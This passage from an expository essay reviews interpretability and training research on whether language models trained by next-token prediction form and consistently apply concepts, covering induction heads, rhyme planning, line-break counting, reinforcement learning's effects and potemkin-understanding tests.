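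The replacement features for "same as" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is close to what the Generality Constraint requires, at least over a small range. The synonym features had to be six times as active as usual, so the experiment again relied on stronger activity than ordinary text produces.

To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. The overlap was also higher than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which share no alphabet. English still has a special status. The features for "large" have stronger direct connections to English words, and the answer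 seems to come out in English unless other features redirect it.

The autoencoder-style features cover only part of this computation. One important step, from "opposite" to "large", works by changing which tokens the model attends to, and the graphs don't show this change.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

All the models discussed so far had been through post-training, so a defender of the argument from training could attribute their concepts to that. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four base models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b) without using autoencoders or feature labels.

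One mechanism in these models fits the sceptic's view well. Each attention layer contains several units called heads, which pick out different information from the earlier text. One type, the induction head, copies tokens. Suppose "waxwing" has appeared as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the text has now reached "w" again. The head finds the token that followed "w" the first time and makes "ax" more probable. This works equally well on nonsense and does not require a concept of a bird.

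Translation can't work like this, because a word and its translation may have different tokens and different numbers of them. So Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that carry a whole word at once. They ran a model on a text in which a word was about to be repeated, and recorded each head's output just before the repetition. They inserted that output into a second run, where the earlier text was scrambled, and checked whether the word's *second* token became more probable. A head that carries only the next token couldn't have this effect, but some heads did. Their effect on the second tokens of random strings was at least three times weaker, so they were not just carrying longer runs of tokens. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", but the heads that carry whole words attend to the word's last token, where models tend to store its meaning.

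The researchers then disabled each group of heads in turn by replacing its output with an average, and gave the models lists of ten words to process:

| Task | Without the token-copying heads | Without the concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translating, giving synonyms or opposites | Unaffected | Much worse |

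Llama-2-7b showed this pattern, and Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. Disabling the token heads gave less clear results in Pythia, possibly because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others were trained on between 2 trillion and more than 15 trillion.

Each kind of damage leaves intact the ability that the other destroys, so the models must have two separate ways of copying. Neurologists use the same reasoning about patients. Feucht and colleagues compare their models to a man who, after a brain injury, read the word "canary" as "parrot" because he could access its meaning but not its letters. With its 32 strongest token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a long sentence it was asked to copy, writing "many times" for "in many cases". In the same condition, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form that kept its meaning.

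A last experiment separated meaning from language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b two prompts, one translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian and the other translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they copied the output of the 80 strongest concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they instead copied the output of a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, the model kept the second prompt's concept but changed the language.

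This study bears more directly on the argument from training than the other studies of large models here. The model uses the same state for "child" whatever the language, its output depends on that state, and the state can be combined with a language other than the one it came from. The inserted activity came from a real prompt at its natural strength, so the objection about brute force doesn't apply. These heads developed from next-token prediction alone, so they are a counterexample to the claim that models trained this way learn only token statistics.

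A sceptic may accept that the model uses one state for "child" and its translations but object that this state only summarises how those words are used. That may be true of the state's origin, but the objection is now about what the state refers to. The evidence is limited to short, familiar words and phrases, and translating "child" requires much less than drawing all the inferences that a person can draw about children. The two routes overlapped more for single-token words. Feucht and colleagues also expect that the models' mostly English training text biased the representations.

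### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for something that rhymed.

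Changing those features at the line break changed the ending, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. The features also influenced the words leading up to the ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model led up to "habit" with a different phrase. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote of a meadow's "verdant green".

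As with Texas, the model is using a representation of a word that has not yet appeared in the text. The result also limits one conclusion people draw from the path-finding task, where next-token training failed to teach models to look ahead. Here a model trained largely by that method does set up an ending in advance, though only by one line. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise.

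Maar and colleagues, in *What's the plan?* (2026), propose a simpler test that needs no replacement model or labelled features. They chose ten families of rhyming words and arranged them in 20 pairs. For each pair, they used the model's average activations to derive a steering vector that is meant to move the model's output from one rhyme family towards the other. They added this vector at an early position, such as the line break, and checked whether the rhyme changed several tokens later. A second version of the test uses questions whose answer is a particular noun. They applied both versions to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so planning can be compared across models that anyone can download.

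### When to end a line

Many texts in the training data, such as old emails and court rulings, limit lines to a fixed width. A person can see when a line is full, but a model receives only tokens, without their lengths, and still has to predict each line break. Alexander uses this example in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* because a line break is itself a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction in the most literal sense.

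Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines will break in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had adapted to every width.

Suppose the width is 50, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop. With the space before it, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the line should break. The model goes through corresponding steps:

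- It estimates how many characters the current line has, by adding up the lengths of its tokens.
- It estimates the width from earlier lines.
- It compares the two to find out how much room remains.
- It compares that with the length of the word it expects next.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together, and 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful. To compare the count with the line width, an attention head in effect rotates one quantity's curve to line up with the other's at a slight offset, so it responds when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together.

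The model does not store the character count along a single direction, even though a linear probe could read the count from its activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the activations to establish what the model does use. Deleting the six-dimensional part that carries the count seriously harmed predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another count changed the prediction to fit the new count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* gives another reason for caution about probes. In the small transformer it studies, deleting the part of the activations that will later carry the count makes no difference early in training, and the count gains influence on the predictions only as the curve takes shape.

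The same state can also be described equally well by ten features or by one continuous quantity. An autoencoder divides the curve among ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Someone who looked only at those features would conclude that the model has ten rough concepts of line length, although one continuous quantity describes the state more simply. The number of "concepts" found with an autoencoder therefore depends partly on the autoencoder. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same structure in four open models. They also compared position features with their automatically generated descriptions and found that some of the descriptions were wrong.

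Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a base model, but Gurnee and colleagues consider line-breaking a natural task for pretrained models and say that even tiny ones can do it. Sinii and Balagansky found that a model's size doesn't by itself determine how well it places line breaks.

The model computes a character count that no token contains, compares it with another quantity and acts on the difference. This is more than recording which tokens tend to precede a line break. However, a character count is a simple concept, and because it is about text, it has no bearing on whether a model's states can refer to objects such as bridges.

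### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz bring such findings together in a theory of understanding. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects:

| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different appearances of one thing or property | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
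| Understanding the state of the world | Different things, by the facts that relate them | Michael Jordan and basketball; the squares of Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled understanding | Many facts, by a rule that covers them all | Modular addition on a clock |

For the second tier, Beckmann and Queloz describe how a network could store a fact. In the simplest case, a single strong weight leads from a feature for the bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco, so activating the first activates the second. Real features are spread over many neurons, but the principle is the same. The three tiers don't quite match the tests for manipulating a concept. A feature that merely unites descriptions of the bridge would reach the first tier if it affected the output, but manipulation also requires that the feature combine with others or lead to inferences. Beckmann and Queloz think such a feature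 usually meets this requirement, because later parts of the network add what is true of a thing by definition, such as that a cat is a mammal.

Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that models understand as people do. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a large model can accumulate for one task, so it ends up with many, some sophisticated and some crude, running at the same time. They compare the model to a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and rarely consult one another. For example, when Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of every sport, including football. Separately, the name raises the probability of "basketball" and lowers that of the alternatives, and the sum of the two effects produces the answer.

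An experiment by Merullo and colleagues suggests that a language model's memorization is to some extent separable from its reasoning. Some weights matter a little for almost every text, while others matter for only a few. Removing the second kind stopped a model from reciting passages and made it worse at answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt largely intact.

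A good mechanism doesn't always determine the model's answer. Other researchers found a circuit that handles the form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to plausibility can overwhelm it. Given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, the model tends not to conclude that some apples are institutions, although it accepts arguments with sensible premises. People make this kind of mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a single principle that explains many cases.

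A single example of a model using concepts is enough to refute the argument from training, but given this mixture, it is risky to infer from one well-studied example that a model uses concepts in general. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes and capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Nobody yet knows what share of a large model's answers depends on mechanisms like the ones in these studies, or whether, on the prompts researchers can't analyze, the model is using concepts that the tools can't detect or no concepts at all.

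## What training after next-token prediction changes

Almost every model that people use in 2026 has been through post-training, and so had Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku when researchers looked for features inside them. For these models, the argument from training has a false premise, that next-token prediction was their only training task. Yudkowsky and Soares note on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that this was true of early models such as GPT-2 and the first GPT-3.

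Besides tuning models on example answers and people's ratings, developers now reward answers that a program confirms are correct, such as a sum or code that passes tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold what a model learned from prediction, so nobody can remove its effects to recover the original predictor.

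### Rewarding a whole answer

Tuning on example answers normally keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. Reinforcement learning changes the target. There is no given text to match, so the model writes a whole answer, a checker scores it, and the score determines the update. In simplified form, the two updates are

prediction: change in weights ∝ direction that makes the actual next token more probable

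reinforcement learning: change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the model's own answer more probable

Suppose a model attempts a sum eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The update makes every token of the right answers more probable, with a weight of 0.75. It makes every token of the wrong answers less probable, including those in any sensible steps, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the sum under this version of the method.

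The two targets can favour different answers. If most texts give the same wrong year for a bridge's opening, a base model does best by favouring that year, while a model rewarded only for the true year does best by always giving the true one. Training with this reward can teach the model to do so only if it already produces the true year at least occasionally.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, quotes a chess example from a September 2026 blog post by Garrin McGoldrick. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another chooses the move with the highest probability of winning, and learns partly from games it generated itself. Suppose 60 per cent of grandmasters would take a pawn, which wins half the time, and 5 per cent would sacrifice a knight, which wins 70 per cent of the time. The first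 program predicts the pawn capture, while the second sacrifices the knight. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor.

He is right about the training task, but the example doesn't show that the second program has concepts. A giant table of the best move in every position would also produce winning moves, and a program that predicts grandmasters well may have to work out why a move is good. A sceptic could restate the premise as "trained only to predict text and then to earn rewards", but the argument would still infer how a model works from what it was trained to do. Any argument that reinforcement learning *must* have produced concepts makes the same inference, and the training objective doesn't settle the method.

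### Two meanings of "next-token predictor"

A current chatbot has been trained on more than next-token prediction, but it is still a next-token predictor in the sense that it writes one token at a time. Lin notes that this remains true when the surrounding software lets it search the web or run code and feeds the results back to it.

After reinforcement learning, the model still outputs a probability for each possible token, but these probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a text would continue. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke most likely ends in a swear word, yet it will often give a different punchline because its training has discouraged swearing.

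The fact that a model writes one token at a time doesn't show whether it manipulates concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to storing a picture as 1s and 0s, which doesn't prevent the picture from showing a red flower. A person at a keyboard also produces one character after another. By the chain rule of probability, next-token probabilities can describe any process that writes text. Calling a chatbot a next-token predictor after further training may therefore be right about its output, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the model.

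### Many attempts by a base model

If a chatbot manipulates concepts, it could have learned to do so from next-token prediction or from post-training. If it learned from prediction, the argument from training is wrong about base models. If it learned from post-training, a sceptic could still deny that base models manipulate concepts, but not that chatbots do.

The best-known evidence that post-training draws on existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

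probability of solving it within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. The following invented figures show how reinforcement learning could improve a model's first attempts while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
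| Chance per attempt on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average solved with one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average solved within 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

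With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school math problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its good answers more often but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

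Distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts they had. Distillation normally uses the next-token loss, so the method that seemed to add new reasoning was itself training on next-token prediction, with better text.

### Replies to Yue

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decline over many attempts can hide real gains. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't improve this result but still narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can prevent it from solving other problems. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass through the training data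 to the twentieth raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

They then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems dropped out. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on difficult benchmarks. (Their method gives wrong answers a negative reward, so the model can learn from a problem it never solves.)

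This makes a falling total weaker evidence that training adds no new abilities. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. If it succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. Chen and colleagues also think that part of the early gain comes from the model following instructions better and giving answers in the expected format.

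The dispute is partly about what "new" means. A transformer gives every token a nonzero probability, so in a trivial sense every possible proof is already among a base model's possible outputs. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they stress that the base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates complex abilities by improving the simple steps that make them up. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten in about one attempt in a thousand. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete all ten in about 35 per cent of attempts. The ability to solve the whole problem looks new, although the model could already do each step half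 the time.

### New combinations

Recombination is one test of whether a model manipulates a concept, so experiments on unfamiliar combinations are more relevant than a count of solved problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 20 from 3, 7 and 2 as (3 + 7) × 2. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with a structure they hadn't met, which suggests they were reusing smaller calculations. They remained unreliable when the nested part of the expression was on the right.

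*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three operations and tested them on unfamiliar chains of two to eight. Models trained only on examples got much worse as the chains grew longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average. It also improved performance on single operations, which the models had never practised separately.

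Other results show limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined features in new ways, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion. On the mathematics problems in *OMEGA* (2025), models improved greatly on separate skills but often couldn't combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that combining skills is easier in programming because parts of a program can simply be joined, while a mathematical problem may require a new strategy.

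These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make recombination much more reliable. They don't show that it creates the representations being recombined, because they all examine the models' answers and not their internal states.

### Comparing models before and after

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning without changing a base model's weights. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as sentences that check a result. For each kind, they found a direction that leads the base model to write that kind of sentence when it is added to the model's activations. The base model then wrote the answers. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which direction to add.

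On average, the method closed 76 per cent of the gap between the base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, for example, the largest base model went from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent correct, close to the 97.2 per cent of its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Using random directions instead of the learned ones made the base model worse. For distilled models, the method closed only 11 per cent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

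For the two larger base models, the method closed only about half the gap on harder mathematics, compared with the figure of 76 per cent. The researchers also chose the directions by how well they helped to predict the reasoning model's tokens, so the directions may contain some of what that model had learned. But there are too few directions to contain the answers to thousands of problems.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic problems. At each stage, they inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and trained probes to detect them from its internal states. The probes for one kind of mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), with no clear trend. The only large change they found was at the final answer. This fits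 the view that reinforcement learning does not change representations, but first-attempt accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest stage they examined also came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and the study covers only arithmetic.

Some evidence suggests that later training can create new features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and concludes that reinforcement learning built them from scratch.

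*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about such claims. It compares the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model, using an autoencoder that describes both with a shared list of features. The standard method listed many features as unique to the chat model that the base model also had. An improved method still found chat-specific features, including some for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user. But even this method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, and the 13 reasoning features may be old ones.

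Du reports a similar mixture in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). The direction that separates true from false statements is almost the same before and after post-training, but the direction for refusing a request changes. Distinguishing truth from falsehood helps a base model predict many kinds of text, while an assistant's rules about what to refuse help it much less.

These comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning relies heavily on representations the model already learned from next-token prediction, combines them in new ways, and adds some new features. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* attributes much of the apparent conflict between the results to how well the base model already suits the task. The experiments by Yue, Chen and Venhoff used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest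 models of 2026.

### Mathematical discoveries

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that current systems can handle abstract ideas. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns solutions to the wave equation, in every spatial dimension. Earlier that year, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes how it used algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had considered a far-fetched tool for this problem. Taking larger and larger pieces of one number system leads back to Erdős's bound, so the model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems.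 The model couldn't have copied this proof, because nobody had found one, and it had to combine ideas from distant fields while respecting what follows from each. That is strong behavioural evidence of recombination, but it doesn't show which internal states produced the proof or what prediction training alone can achieve. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its developers credited reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about fluid flow in September 2026 took roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. A base model working by itself has no reinforcement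 learning, extra computation or other agents to help it.

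## Whether models apply concepts consistently

A system that proves a new theorem has combined concepts successfully at least once, but having a concept also requires applying it with some reliability. Someone who can recognise a haiku only when the question comes in familiar words has a shaky grasp of what a haiku is. An intermediate view is therefore possible between the argument from training and the claim that good prediction requires concepts. On this view, next-token training can produce concepts but affects how reliably a model applies them, and it should be possible to predict from the training task where the model will fail to apply them correctly.

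### Probable answers come more easily

The best-known test of this idea is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They reasoned that a model trained to judge how probable a text is would do better when the right answer is a probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. One task was to swap each article with the word before it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best when the result was a grammatical sentence, although the rule is the same for any string of words.

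In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. One test was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 places turns "stay" into "fgnl", and shifting back recovers the original text whatever the message is. The model's accuracy was 92 per cent when the answers were the most probable texts, but only 47 per cent when they were the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones.

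Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones, but o1-preview nearly closed this gap. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, though using second letters took far more tokens. The gap reappeared in harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

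Bayes' rule shows how probability can interfere with a rule that a model does apply. Suppose a model's decoding is slightly noisy and favours the correct word over a similar one by 9 to 1. If both words are equally likely at that point in the message, the correct word has a probability of 90 per cent. If the wrong word is 20 times as likely there, the odds become 9 to 20, and the correct word's probability falls to 31 per cent. If the model decoded without noise, the relative likelihood of the two words would make no difference.

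These results are therefore evidence that the models decode imperfectly, not that they fail to decode at all. Guessing likely text would not produce an improbable message, yet o1-preview got nearly half of the improbable messages right. Its scores date from 2024 and don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

When researchers asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, it did so clearly and correctly, but it failed to rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When they asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call such cases potemkins, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

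Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can establish that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Suppose that everyone who is wrong about haiku believes either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables or that any three lines will do. One question is then enough, because anyone who rejects a 5-8-5 poem must have the right rule, 5-7-5. A model that accepts 5-7-5 poems only if they mention nature would also reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass, but it would wrongly reject every haiku that doesn't mention nature. Their term for a smallest set of questions that is enough to test people is a "keystone". A keystone is a valid test for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

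They used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after a correct definition, the models often failed to use the concept:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
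| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would give a rate of 1.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, that students also pass exams with memorised definitions, and that the study has no human baseline. The post halves all three rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification rate. It still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

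The lack of a human baseline is the most serious of these problems, because the central claim is that people don't fail in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but did not measure how often people make them. A correct definition is also weak evidence that a language model understands a concept, since its training text probably contains many definitions of terms like "haiku". They partly answer this objection with another analysis, which required models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly.

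In another of their tests, a model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, without having to define it, and later judges whether its output is an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, in less than 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 also contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which has had less training in reasoning. This kind of incoherence is evidently not a fixed consequence of starting from next-token prediction.

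A third procedure found no such improvement. Models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. DeepSeek-R1's grade differed from the expected one in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for V3. This measure is harder to interpret, because a slip in working out an answer counts as much as a misunderstanding of the concept.

### Agreement across tasks and formats

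*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest comparison for newer models. It had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, check their own answers on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged whether their own example of a concept was valid, but only 0.60 for lists of examples.

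In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, but there were too few trials to distinguish this from chance. The model may also have rewritten the question badly, so this failure doesn't establish that it failed to apply the concept consistently.

A model can also be consistent but wrong. In a medical test based on errors that physicians had confirmed, the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the errors. One possible reason is that a model that uses the same wrong standard to write and check an answer will approve its own mistakes. Such a model could have a single, stable but incorrect concept.

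Dragonevskiy's two-author theorem implies that even a perfect predictor's answers can depend on style. Dragonevskiy also measured how much the answers of real, small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, depend on the format of a question. A test registered in advance found almost no contradiction between related claims within a single format. A later analysis compared a Russian yes-or-no format with an English true-or-false one. On average, the probabilities for the same claim differed by 0.30 in the smallest model, 0.04 in a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 0.13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers.

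Some of this difference may come from the models' weaker Russian rather than a weak grasp of the concepts. The near-perfect consistency within a format is also less impressive than it looks, because the larger models gave most claims a probability close to 0 or 1, and a model that gives such extreme probabilities can be consistent whether or not its answers are correct.

Stronger models do much better on a related test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. The models had to give a probability for some questions and a decision for others. Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict each model's answers from a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of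 answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

They also described the same decision in three ways:

- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Act on the understanding that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.
- Accept a bet that wins 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

Someone who cares only about average results should act at the same probability under all three descriptions. Weaker models responded differently to the three descriptions and often required more certainty before accepting the bet. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison.

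The study is about beliefs rather than concepts, and it infers them from behaviour alone. GPT-5.6 Terra has also had post-training, so its consistency isn't evidence about base models. But the result is evidence that the inconsistency of small models isn't a permanent effect of training on next-token prediction.

### Categories that differ from people's

A model could also consistently apply a category that people don't use. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 puzzles to study this. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 human-defined concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". An independent annotator correctly identified the intended concept for about 97 per cent of the puzzles.

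The models' internal states grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as whether they move, disappear or change colour. Puzzles about moving objects often lay close together even when they belonged to different human concepts and had quite different rules. Similarly, Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In both cases, the model's categories suit the output it has to produce.

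Larger models don't necessarily judge meaning more like people do. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, cite an earlier comparison by Shani and others, in which a model's size did not predict how well it agreed with human judgments of meaning. In their own tests, larger models generally agreed slightly less than smaller ones with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. They suggest this may be because their method used only the last layer, whereas larger models may encode more of the meaning in middle layers.

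These findings are evidence that models do not use concepts as people do, but not that models lack concepts, since a category can be stable and useful without matching a human one.

### Training on sets of words

If next-token training leaves concepts unreliable, a different objective might make them more reliable. Several research groups have tried giving models credit for any word that expresses the right meaning. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) gives the example of a text that breaks off after "practice the following sun". A base model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32 per cent each. The actual next word is "safety", so ordinary training raises the probability of "safety" and lowers that of "protection", as if that word were a mistake.

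Zhang and colleagues replace the usual target with a set of words that fit the context:

concept loss = −log (sum of the probabilities of all words in the set)

With "safety" and "protection" in the set, the loss is −log 0.64, or 0.45, compared with 1.14 for "safety" alone. Lowering the concept loss raises the scores of both words.

Ordinary next-token training can teach a model that both words fit, rather than that "protection" is a mistake. Suppose that writers choose "protection" 32 per cent of the time in this context, and that the model already gives it that probability. When a writer chooses "protection", training raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.68. In the other 68 per cent of cases, training lowers its score by an amount proportional to 0.32. Over many texts, these changes cancel out, so the model keeps giving "protection" the correct probability. However, the model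 has to learn from many separate texts that both words fit, while the concept loss provides this information in one.

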